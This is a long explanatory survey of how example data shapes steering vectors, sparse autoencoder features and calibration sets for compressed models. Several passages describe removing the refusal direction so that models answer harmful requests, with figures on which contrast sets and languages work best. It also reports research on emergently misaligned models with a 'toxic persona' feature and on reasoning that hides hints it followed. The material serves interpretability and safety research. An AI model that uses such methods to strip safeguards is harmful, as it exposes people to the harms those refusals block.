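According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early method called Activation Addition used a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition extended it to many pairs. Most of the studies below still use only 32 to 250 examples per group.

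### What else gets into the vector

The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose activations have only three entries. The first is 1 when the model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise, the second is 2 for requests about chemistry and 0 for other requests, and the third is 1 for English and −1 for German. An engineer who wants a refusal vector collects refused requests that are all in English, and 80% are about chemistry. The answered requests are half English and half German, and 10% are about chemistry.

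| | Refusal | Chemistry | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, refused requests | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Average, answered requests | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Steering vector | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

Refusal makes up only a quarter of this vector's squared length. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a German question about gardening would make a refusal more likely, but would also push the model towards English and chemistry. Prompt length, politeness or formatting can enter the vector in the same way.

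More generally, suppose that feature k adds a vector uₖ to the activation whenever it is present, and that its share of the examples is pₖ⁺ in one group and pₖ⁻ in the other. If b is the direction of the behaviour itself, then

v = b + Σ (pₖ⁺ − pₖ⁻) uₖ

However unusual a topic is, it affects the steering vector only if it is more common in one group of examples than in the other, because otherwise it cancels out. Collecting more examples in the same proportions doesn't remove this effect and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong vector.

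Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how an overrepresented topic in the examples affects a steering vector. They built vectors for ten concepts, once from examples with a natural spread of topics and once from the same number of examples with about 90% on a single topic. With the skewed examples, the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic's direction was 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the topic's component from the vector brought the score back up to 0.583, so the topic explains the whole loss.

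That vector differed slightly from the plain recipe, because they subtracted the average of all the concepts instead of a single comparison group. A 90% skew is also extreme. Their remedy keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 without being given the topics. But it needs examples of those other concepts, which someone also has to choose.

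Answer labels are a subtler confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the model's mistakes are mostly on questions with the same correct answer, contrasting its successes with its failures gives a vector that favours one label regardless of what the sentences mean.

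### One refusal direction or eleven?

The best-known steering vector is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), deriving it from harmful requests in three safety collections and harmless requests in a general instruction dataset. Removing the direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. People now use the method to stop downloadable models from refusing requests.

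Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, varied the refused examples. They built eleven directions from different kinds of request, such as hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer and questions that treat the model as a person. Most of the directions used harmless examples from the same pool, so the differences come from the refused requests. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

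Adding any of the eleven vectors nevertheless had much the same effect. On Gemma-2-9B, refusals rose from 50% to 92–100% for requests that warranted refusal, and to 93–100% for those that didn't, also from 50%. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for the vectors' effects to differ, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The one clear exception was on Qwen-7B, where the vector built from incomplete questions left both rates at about 50%, while every other vector raised them to 90% or more.

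The wording of refusals depended on the example prompts. Vectors built from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human. Some of the safety sets produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers, and others produced warnings about harm and illegality. Someone who asked a harmless question could therefore be told that the model is only a machine or that the request is illegal, depending on a few dozen prompts they never saw.

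The choice of contrast set matters far more when removing a direction than when adding one. For some of the directions, the table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused.

| Refused examples used | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
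| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture probably works well because averaging over many kinds of refusal cancels what is specific to each and leaves what they share. A safety tester who removed only the hate-speech direction from Gemma would greatly overestimate how robust its refusals are. The refusal-direction measurements on compressed models described earlier could mislead in the same way, since each relies on a single contrast set.

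### Which vectors fail

Steering often fails on individual prompts even when it works on average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of prompts for each. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week, and differed only in the answer already filled in. This design keeps differences in topic and length almost entirely out of the vector. The vectors still moved about a third of the test answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

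Two measurements on the examples predicted which behaviours would steer well. One was agreement, or how closely the difference within each pair aligned with the final vector. The other was separation, the distance between the two groups' averages along the vector divided by the spread within the groups.

Braun then tried seven prompt formats, with or without instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 across formats, yet no format was clearly best. Behaviours that steered well with one format mostly steered well with the others. This correlation was much weaker for individual questions, and sometimes negative, so the format can determine which questions a vector works on even if it barely affects the average.

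Adding instructions also increased the agreement between pairs without improving the steering. One likely reason is that the same instruction in every positive prompt adds the same component to every difference. High agreement can then come from a shared confound, so it is a poor target when improving a contrast set. Braun's results come from one model released in 2023 and from the probabilities of single answer tokens, so they may not carry over to long answers from newer models.

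Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no link between separation and how well steering worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, and had another model grade the answers. The correlation between separation and the trait score across behaviours was −0.045.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the groups, without dividing by the spread. Two groups whose averages are 10 units apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 20, while groups 2 units apart barely overlap if each has a spread of 0.5. A confound can also increase the raw difference without improving the steering. They also describe the measure inconsistently, as a difference in activations in one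 place and a difference in trait scores in another.

In the tests, steering worked much better for personality traits than for public figures. It scored 90.8 out of 100 for traits, slightly better than asking the model to adopt the trait. For public figures it scored 51.4, while asking the model to answer as the figure scored 89.1. An average difference between prompts can apparently make a model more agreeable, but it doesn't supply the facts needed to answer as Marie Curie.

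### Should the examples come from the model's own training?

The examples that taught a model to refuse might give the best refusal vector. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues tested this idea in *Genesis Steering* (2026) on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose data isn't. They took 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers from each of seven safety datasets. The score below is the share of test prompts on which some strength of the vector reversed the model's behaviour without garbling the answer, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts.

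| Source of the examples | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | No | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| HH-RLHF | No | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 73.0% | 66.7% |

The choice of dataset clearly matters, with a gap between best and worst of 26 points on Tülu and 29 on Llama. But the differences don't seem to arise because a model was trained on the examples. The three datasets used in Tülu's training beat the others by an average of 6.6 points on Tülu and by 9.0 points on Llama, which isn't known to have been trained on any of them. The CoCoNot rows left out of Tülu's training also worked as well as those included. Much of the average advantage comes from the poor result for Do-Not-Answer.

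Bodin and colleagues also tried selecting likely training examples automatically, using scores based mainly on how well the model predicts each response. On Tülu, the examples that ranked highest across these scores gave 97.9%, which is within the range for random subsets of the same size (94.9% to 98.1%, with an average of 96.6%). On Llama, the highest-ranked examples gave 83.7%, well below the 94.3% from random subsets, and selecting by one individual score produced a vector that reached only 48.9%. Someone who doesn't know what a model was trained on would do better to sample at random from several good datasets than to choose the examples the model predicts best.

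### When the source hardly matters

The strongest evidence against steering vectors depending on the data comes from Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. To make the model mention the hint more often, they used a contrast set of reasoning that mentioned it and reasoning that didn't.

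On Gemma-3 12B, the vector raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 points on MMLU questions, 10 on reasoning puzzles and 6 on graduate-level science questions. These gains depended on where the researchers applied the vector, but hardly at all on where its examples came from. A vector built from one kind of hint or one set of questions worked about as well on a different kind or set as a vector built specifically for that kind or set. Even examples written from a template, with no real reasoning by the model, gave almost the same result.

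The evidence is limited, as steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in the largest of three models. The researchers also chose a separate layer for each vector, so the effects of the layer and the data can't be separated. Across datasets, the effect of a transferred vector had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test setting, but this fell to 0.75 when the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the test questions. Across kinds of hint, it fell from 0.87 to 0.41.

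The result still fits the formula above. Both groups of examples answered the same kinds of question with the same kind of hint, so those features cancelled, leaving the difference in whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vectors that help Qwen2.5-7B work in other languages. Vectors built from a sentence-comparison task raised accuracy on school mathematics from 73.6% to 77.0%, and vectors built from the mathematics problems themselves raised it to 76.5%.

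The choice of example prompts matters a great deal when the two groups differ in something besides the behaviour, or when the examples cover only one form of the behaviour and the goal is to remove every form. The subject that both groups share matters much less.

### English examples and other languages

Most contrast sets are in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages and removed the English refusal direction from several models. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every language. Directions built from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked as well, usually raising compliance to about 90% or more. Yoruba was the weak case, where the models already answered most harmful requests before the removal.

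In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered.

| Language | Before steering | English refusal vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Ivanova stresses that the protection in Bashkir and Tajik is incomplete, but it is still a drop of nearly 50 points from a vector built without either language. Building the vector from Bashkir or Tajik prompts instead doesn't look promising. Removing the Bashkir vector left English compliance at 6%, about where it started, and removing either vector did little even in its own language. The model's activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily in Bashkir and Tajik, and a contrast set can capture only a difference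 that the model already makes. Speakers of these languages need a model that has learned to refuse in them, which better example prompts can't provide.

English examples may work less well for other kinds of behaviour. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares vectors for positive and negative tone built from English word lists with vectors built from lists in several languages. Using the multilingual lists changed success in English by less than a point on all three models, but helped in languages with less training text, such as Icelandic.

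Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) made the widest comparison in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They built a vector in each of 31 languages for the difference between Qwen3-32B's normal assistant manner and its manner when playing a role. Cosine similarity with the English vector ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89 with each other, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences.

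These large differences in direction had only a small effect on behaviour. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests with a prompt telling the model to play an unscrupulous character. Without steering, the model gave useful help with the harmful requests 51.1% of the time, and strong steering towards the assistant manner cut this to 22.9%. Steering away from the assistant manner with a language's own vector produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than doing so with the English vector. When steering towards it, the language's own vector reduced harmful help statistically significantly more than the English one at only one strength, by 1.8 points.

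A threshold set on English data is a bigger problem. Some engineers intervene only when the model's activation falls too far from the assistant manner, and they set that threshold from English conversations. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's ordinary activation was within the threshold in English but outside it in all 30 other languages, and furthest outside in those with the least text. The program would therefore keep correcting ordinary conversations in Swahili but not in English. For this model, an engineer could reasonably use the direction from English but should measure the threshold separately in each language.

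## What does a sparse autoencoder miss because of its training text?

Anyone who builds a steering vector must already know which behaviour to look for. Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to avoid this requirement, because an autoencoder should find many concepts the model uses, including ones nobody thought to look for. But the autoencoder learns these concepts from the model's activations on text that someone chose, so it may miss a concept that is rare in that text.

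### Two objectives and a limited number of features

An autoencoder turns a model's activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S(z) can be the number of active features and λ sets how much each one adds to the penalty. Some designs instead keep only the k most active features for each token. Researchers then read the passages that most activate a feature and label the feature, for example "percent signs" or "sarcasm".

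The engineer fixes the number of features before training, so patterns in the text compete for them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out who wins in a simple case. Suppose pattern i occurs in a share pᵢ of tokens, and each time adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. Without its own feature, the pattern adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs. With one, it adds only λ. The feature therefore saves

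pᵢ(1 − λ)

per token on average, and an autoencoder with room for N features does best by learning the N most frequent patterns.

The table applies this to four invented patterns, with λ = 0.1 and room for three features.

| Pattern | Occurrences per million tokens of web text | Loss saved | Occurrences per million tokens of chats | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 4,000 | 3,600 | 200 | 180 |
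| Legal phrases | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 270 |
| Python code | 500 | 450 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 900 |

When the autoencoder is trained on web text, it has no feature for harmful requests; when it is trained on chats, it has that feature but lacks one for sports results. The web version still removes 99.8% of the reconstruction error on web text, so you can't tell from its overall score that anything is missing.

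The size of a pattern's activations matters as well as its frequency. If a pattern adds a vector of length a, its feature lowers the loss by p(a² − λ), so a rare pattern with large activations can lower it more than a common one with small activations. Some concepts also vary continuously, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by using more and more features to represent one of them. In an extreme simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million features discovered only 3 million patterns for this reason, though they don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. Rare patterns are also slower to learn, even when the autoencoder has enough features for them. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average training signal for an isolated feature is proportional to how often it is active.

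Real autoencoders roughly follow the frequency rule. In those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those it rarely mentioned did not. The largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, but researchers could find features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled the model's own, so a missing feature could mean that the concept was rare in the autoencoder's text or that the model itself had learned it poorly. Separating these explanations requires keeping the model fixed and changing the autoencoder's training text.

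### Refusal in web pages and in chats

In 2024, researchers trained two sparse autoencoders on the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. One used text from the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, all wrapped in the model's chat format. Each explained about 81% of the variance in the model's activations on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other kind.

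The gap was much wider for refusal. The researchers tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from as few features as possible. One feature from the chat autoencoder did at least as well as 32 from the web autoencoder. Two of the three most relevant chat features were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web autoencoder's most relevant feature was often active at the end of an assistant's answer, and its second most relevant was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

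They also removed single features from the model's activations and sent it 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat feature closest to the refusal direction prevented refusals slightly more often than removing the direction itself. Removing the closest web feature was less effective. That feature seemed to respond to words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. This fits the frequency rule, since the web has plenty of text about bombs but few requests for a chatbot's help in building them.

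The training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base model or the chat model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations from chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. Even 100 million tokens of users' messages, without replies, worked better than the full 400 million tokens of web text.

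The researchers call these results preliminary. They used one tiny model and trained only one autoencoder for each combination of text and model, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. But all three autoencoders trained on some form of the chat data outperformed the one trained on web data, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### When general text is enough

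Autoencoders trained on general text often work well on chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of general text. Testing on chats instead raised the share of variance left unexplained by about 5%, and switching to each model's chat version added only 2% to 3%. The Qwen2.5 models lost almost nothing, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pre-training data.

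They also tried to rebuild Gemma-2-2B's refusal direction from the autoencoder's features. A copy built from 64 features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real direction. But removing this copy from the model's activations cut its safety score on harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as removing the real direction did. The autoencoder had captured most of what drives refusal, but spread it across dozens of features. Someone looking for a single "refusal" feature might have concluded that the autoencoder had missed refusal.

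A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model doesn't always work on the chat version. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports success on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failure on the first version of Gemma 2B. The remedy can require little data. After further training on 5 million activations from Mistral's chat model, the base model's autoencoder was about as good as one trained from scratch for the chat model on 800 million tokens. Developers can also provide interpretability tools for chat models from the start, as Google DeepMind (2025) did for Gemma 3.

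The most impressive example of general text being enough comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. They used an autoencoder trained on the base model with documents from its pre-training data. To find relevant features, they took 44 prompts that brought out the behaviour and compared the model's activations on them before and after fine-tuning.

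In the pre-training documents, a "toxic persona" feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it was most active on prompts that tried to make the model drop its rules. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. A feature that controlled a chat model's behavior could therefore be found without chat text.

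These results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's autoencoder was large enough to represent much rarer patterns. It had 2.1 million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 64 times as many features and 340 times as many tokens as the autoencoders for the small Qwen model. Ordinary documents also contain many cruel characters but few chatbots declining requests. General text can be enough if the autoencoder is large and the behaviour has some counterpart in what people write.

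There is also evidence that some features don't depend on the corpus. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that autoencoders trained on different kinds of text recovered shared features. However, this result comes from embedding models, which represent texts as vectors and don't write replies.

### More text, or different tokens from the same text

The amount of text affects the features even when its source stays the same. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, once by the encoder directions that detect them and once by the decoder directions that rebuild the activation. A feature had a consistent partner if both pairings gave it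 the same one, and it was strictly matched if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. ReLU is an older design with a sparsity penalty, and BatchTopK limits the number of active features directly.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: consistent partner | BatchTopK: strictly matched | ReLU: consistent partner | ReLU: strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
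| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A feature can have a consistent partner in another autoencoder and still respond to different text. In one such pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Yet the autoencoders trained on less text reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so checking reconstruction alone would not have revealed that most of the individual features were different.

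Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing tokens from the same text. With random sampling, activations that are common in the text are also common in the sample. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the activation least like those it has already chosen, which favours unusual ones. At 5 million tokens, the activations it chose were 29% longer on average than those in the full text.

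Random sampling gave better reconstruction and generally did better on tests of changing one behaviour without disturbing others. Farthest-point sampling produced features that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons. The better method therefore depends on what the autoencoder is for. Farthest-point sampling might also help with rare concepts, but none of these tests measured that.

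### The part played by chance

Two autoencoders trained on identical text can learn different features because each starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and the two versions shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose used the same kind of strict matching that Ghosh and colleagues later used. A low match between autoencoders trained on different texts is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the difference.

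The data-budget results shouldn't be dismissed as chance, though. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features have the same position number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless both started from the same random weights. If they did, the steady rise from 2% to 29% is mostly an effect of the data, and autoencoders with different seeds would probably match less well.

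Chance, like the choice of text, affects rare features most. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. The features that were active least often were the least likely to reappear. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

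Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another, although they used a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did, and removing them did little damage to the model's predictions. As a group, these unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders had often divided that region differently rather than missed it.

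A feature can matter for safety even if it has little effect on average prediction. For example, if a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million, removing the feature responsible would barely change the model's average prediction score.

Some seed dependence has a technical cause that researchers can remove. In some models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, and each autoencoder reconstructs that direction from a different set of features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. The share of the 50 most important features that reappeared with a new seed rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the model. They also found that an autoencoder can explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside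 that direction unexplained.

The training text can also change how much an autoencoder's features depend on the random seed. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on Pythia-2.8B, a model with no instruction training. The two autoencoders shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had written, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a set of instructions and answers. In tests on five other models, the model's own text had no such advantage over ordinary web text, so the low overlap with FLAN seems to come from its being unfamiliar to the model. This complicates the advice to train on the behaviour of interest, because text that is unusual for a model may give less repeatable features.

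### The examples used to search

Even if an autoencoder has learned the right feature, someone still has to find it among thousands or millions, usually with another set of example prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) searched about 131,000 features in Gemma 2 for ones that showed whether a question could be answered from the information given. The search used 2,000 questions about short passages, and the best features were then tested on other kinds of question.

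The best autoencoder features were about 80% accurate on the original kind of question. Several also worked well on equations with missing variables, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions but didn't beat the best single feature on other kinds. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, reached about 90% on the original questions but failed on questions about celebrities' ages, so it generalised poorly too.

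An earlier layer did have good features for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities. The search had missed them because other features worked better on short passages. Heindrich and colleagues didn't vary the autoencoders' training text, so their study shows a separate way to miss a concept, one that retraining on better text wouldn't fix.

OpenAI's search depended on its prompts too. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the examples from fine-tuning, without the 44 prompts that revealed malicious answers, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and two of the ten features that most strongly controlled the behaviour fell outside the top 1,000.

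### When nobody finds a feature

Paulo and Belrose describe a hope among researchers that a complete list of a model's features would let them check claims such as "a model will never lie". The evidence above makes that hope hard to sustain with current autoencoders. If a developer searches for a feature linked to deceiving users and finds none, the model might still deceive them. The training text might have contained too little deception, or the autoencoder might have had too few features. The concept might be spread over 64 features, or the autoencoder might have missed it because of its random seed. The feature might also respond only to prompts unlike those used in the search.

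Finding a feature is much stronger evidence than not finding one, because researchers can test a feature they have found by strengthening or weakening it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with new seeds helps only if it missed a feature by chance. If a feature appears in a share q of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Three runs would all miss a feature with q = 0.75 less than 2% of the time, but ten runs would all miss one with q = 0.05 about 60% of the time. If the training text lacks the concept, every run is likely to miss it.

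A developer could make a negative finding more informative by first checking whether the autoencoder has a feature for a behaviour the model is known to have. The web-trained autoencoder for Qwen would have done badly on this test, since the model refused harmful requests but none of the autoencoder's features represented refusal well. The known behaviour should be about as rare in the autoencoder's training text as the one under investigation, because finding a common concept is weak evidence that the autoencoder would capture a rare one.

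Linear probes are also worth using. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that they beat autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can't be used to find a behaviour that nobody has thought of, and its examples can be as narrow as any contrast set. If neither a probe nor autoencoders trained on relevant text with several seeds show any sign of deception, that is some evidence against deception in situations like those tested, but much weaker evidence about situations that none of the texts covered.

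## Can the choice be avoided or made by rule?

Someone who publishes a compressed model might prefer not to decide whose text goes into the calibration set. They could use a method that needs no text, have the model write its own, or let a program pick texts by a formula. They could also make the choice themselves by a general rule, such as giving every group of users equal weight.

### Using no data

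Plain rounding needs no calibration text, and at 4 bits it reduces accuracy only slightly. Jiang and colleagues measured the average accuracies in the table on six models, which averaged 64.3% before compression. They used generic text for the three methods that need calibration data.

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding (no text) | 62.7% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| GPTQ | 63.8% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
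| AWQ | 63.5% | 60.3% | 30.8% |
| SignRound V2 | 63.3% | 62.3% | 53.6% |

Calibration text adds at most 1.1 points at 4 bits, but between 2.6 and 7.3 points at 3 bits. Pruning without data is far worse. When Xu and colleagues deleted the smallest 60% of the weights of a 70-billion-weight LLaMA, it kept 35.5% of its original scores. It kept 75.2% when they used SparseGPT with their equal mixture. (For removing whole experts there are scores that need no text, such as AIMER's.)

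Newer data-free methods do much better than plain rounding. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *SINQ*, found that they could estimate roughly how large each input usually is from the weights alone. Training adjusts a weight according to the inputs that reach it, so inputs that were large during training tend to have columns of weights with a smaller spread. SINQ rescales the rows and columns to even out their spreads before rounding, which has an effect similar to AWQ's. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised the perplexity of Qwen3-32B on Wikipedia from 7.60 to 30.78, while SINQ raised it only to 8.79. Muller and colleagues report that adding calibration data improves the results further. Salmani, Sharify and Mostafa (2026), in *DualQuant*, also derive scales from the weights and use them when storing activations in 4 bits. On most models and formats, their method matched or beat SmoothQuant,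 which measures activations on calibration text.

One practical reason to avoid calibration data is privacy. *CafeQ* (2025) points out that privacy rules may forbid calibrating on medical records or biometric data, even when the model will process exactly that data.

But a method without calibration text is not neutral. Plain rounding treats every direction in the activations alike, yet it affects users unequally, as the silenced Korean, Chinese and Thai tokens showed. SINQ estimates typical inputs from traces that training left in the weights, so what counts as typical presumably depends on the developer's training mixture. Using no data can still be fairer than using the wrong data, as it was for most of the languages in the GPTQ experiments on Llama.

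### Letting the model write the text

Williams and colleagues proposed self-calibration, in which the model being compressed writes the calibration set. They give it only the token that marks the start of a text, then sample until the text ends or reaches 2,048 tokens. They join short texts together and repeat the process until they have 128 full-length examples. They reason that a model's own output resembles its training data, which outsiders usually can't get.

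They tried this on five models with two 4-bit quantization methods and two pruning methods. The table shows average accuracy after SparseGPT removed half the weights.

| Model | Original | C4 | WikiText | Model's own text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7% | 49.7% | 48.3% | 50.8% | 43.4% |
| Phi-2 | 65.8% | 54.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| OPT 6.7B | 57.4% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 52.7% | 47.7% |
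| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 57.3% | 55.5% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 53.8% | 47.3% |

In 11 of the 20 combinations of model and method, calibrating on the model's own text matched or beat every alternative. None of the 11 involved Mistral or Llama, the two strongest models. The largest gain over C4 in the table is for Phi-2, whose developers trained it heavily on text written by another model, so C4's web pages were probably a poor sample of its training data.

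Such text mostly represents the uses of the people who wrote the training data. The first three texts from Gemma were an encyclopaedia-style entry on a German assault rifle, an advertisement for a Mercedes dealer in Houston and a forum post about cars. People who ask a model to fix a spreadsheet or translate a letter don't write like that. A chat model may produce text closer to its use, but in the MOIR experiments it tended to write in one helpful tone.

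The choice of language also remains when a model writes its own calibration text. Gemma, Mistral and Llama can write in several languages, so Williams and colleagues started each text from these models with a common English word to keep the comparison with English corpora and tests fair. That was reasonable for their experiment, but a publisher who copied the setting would be choosing English.

Self-written text can also miss abilities that the model has. In Xu and colleagues' heavy pruning test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, self-calibration preserved 26.4% of the model's coding ability, far more than C4 (0.4%) but about half as much as the equal mixture (52.3%). Their improved method, IGSP, prompts the model for four kinds of text, then keeps examples of suitable difficulty with few repeated phrases. It raised average retention to 57.1%, compared with 46.7% for self-calibration and 58.8% for the equal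 mixture. On Qwen2.5-7B, it slightly beat the equal mixture. Xu and colleagues still chose which four abilities the text would cover, and that choice does not protect any others.

### Choosing texts by their vocabulary

A formula could pick texts without anyone judging which subjects matter. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, start from the fact that a few words make up most of any corpus while most words are rare, so a random sample misses much of the vocabulary. Their method, ZipCal, builds the calibration set one text at a time. At each step it adds the text s that maximises

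|V(s) \ V(chosen)|

which is the number of distinct tokens in s that none of the chosen texts contains. It never runs the model, so selection takes about 11 seconds on average. COLA, the selection method of He and colleagues, does run the model and took about 41 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

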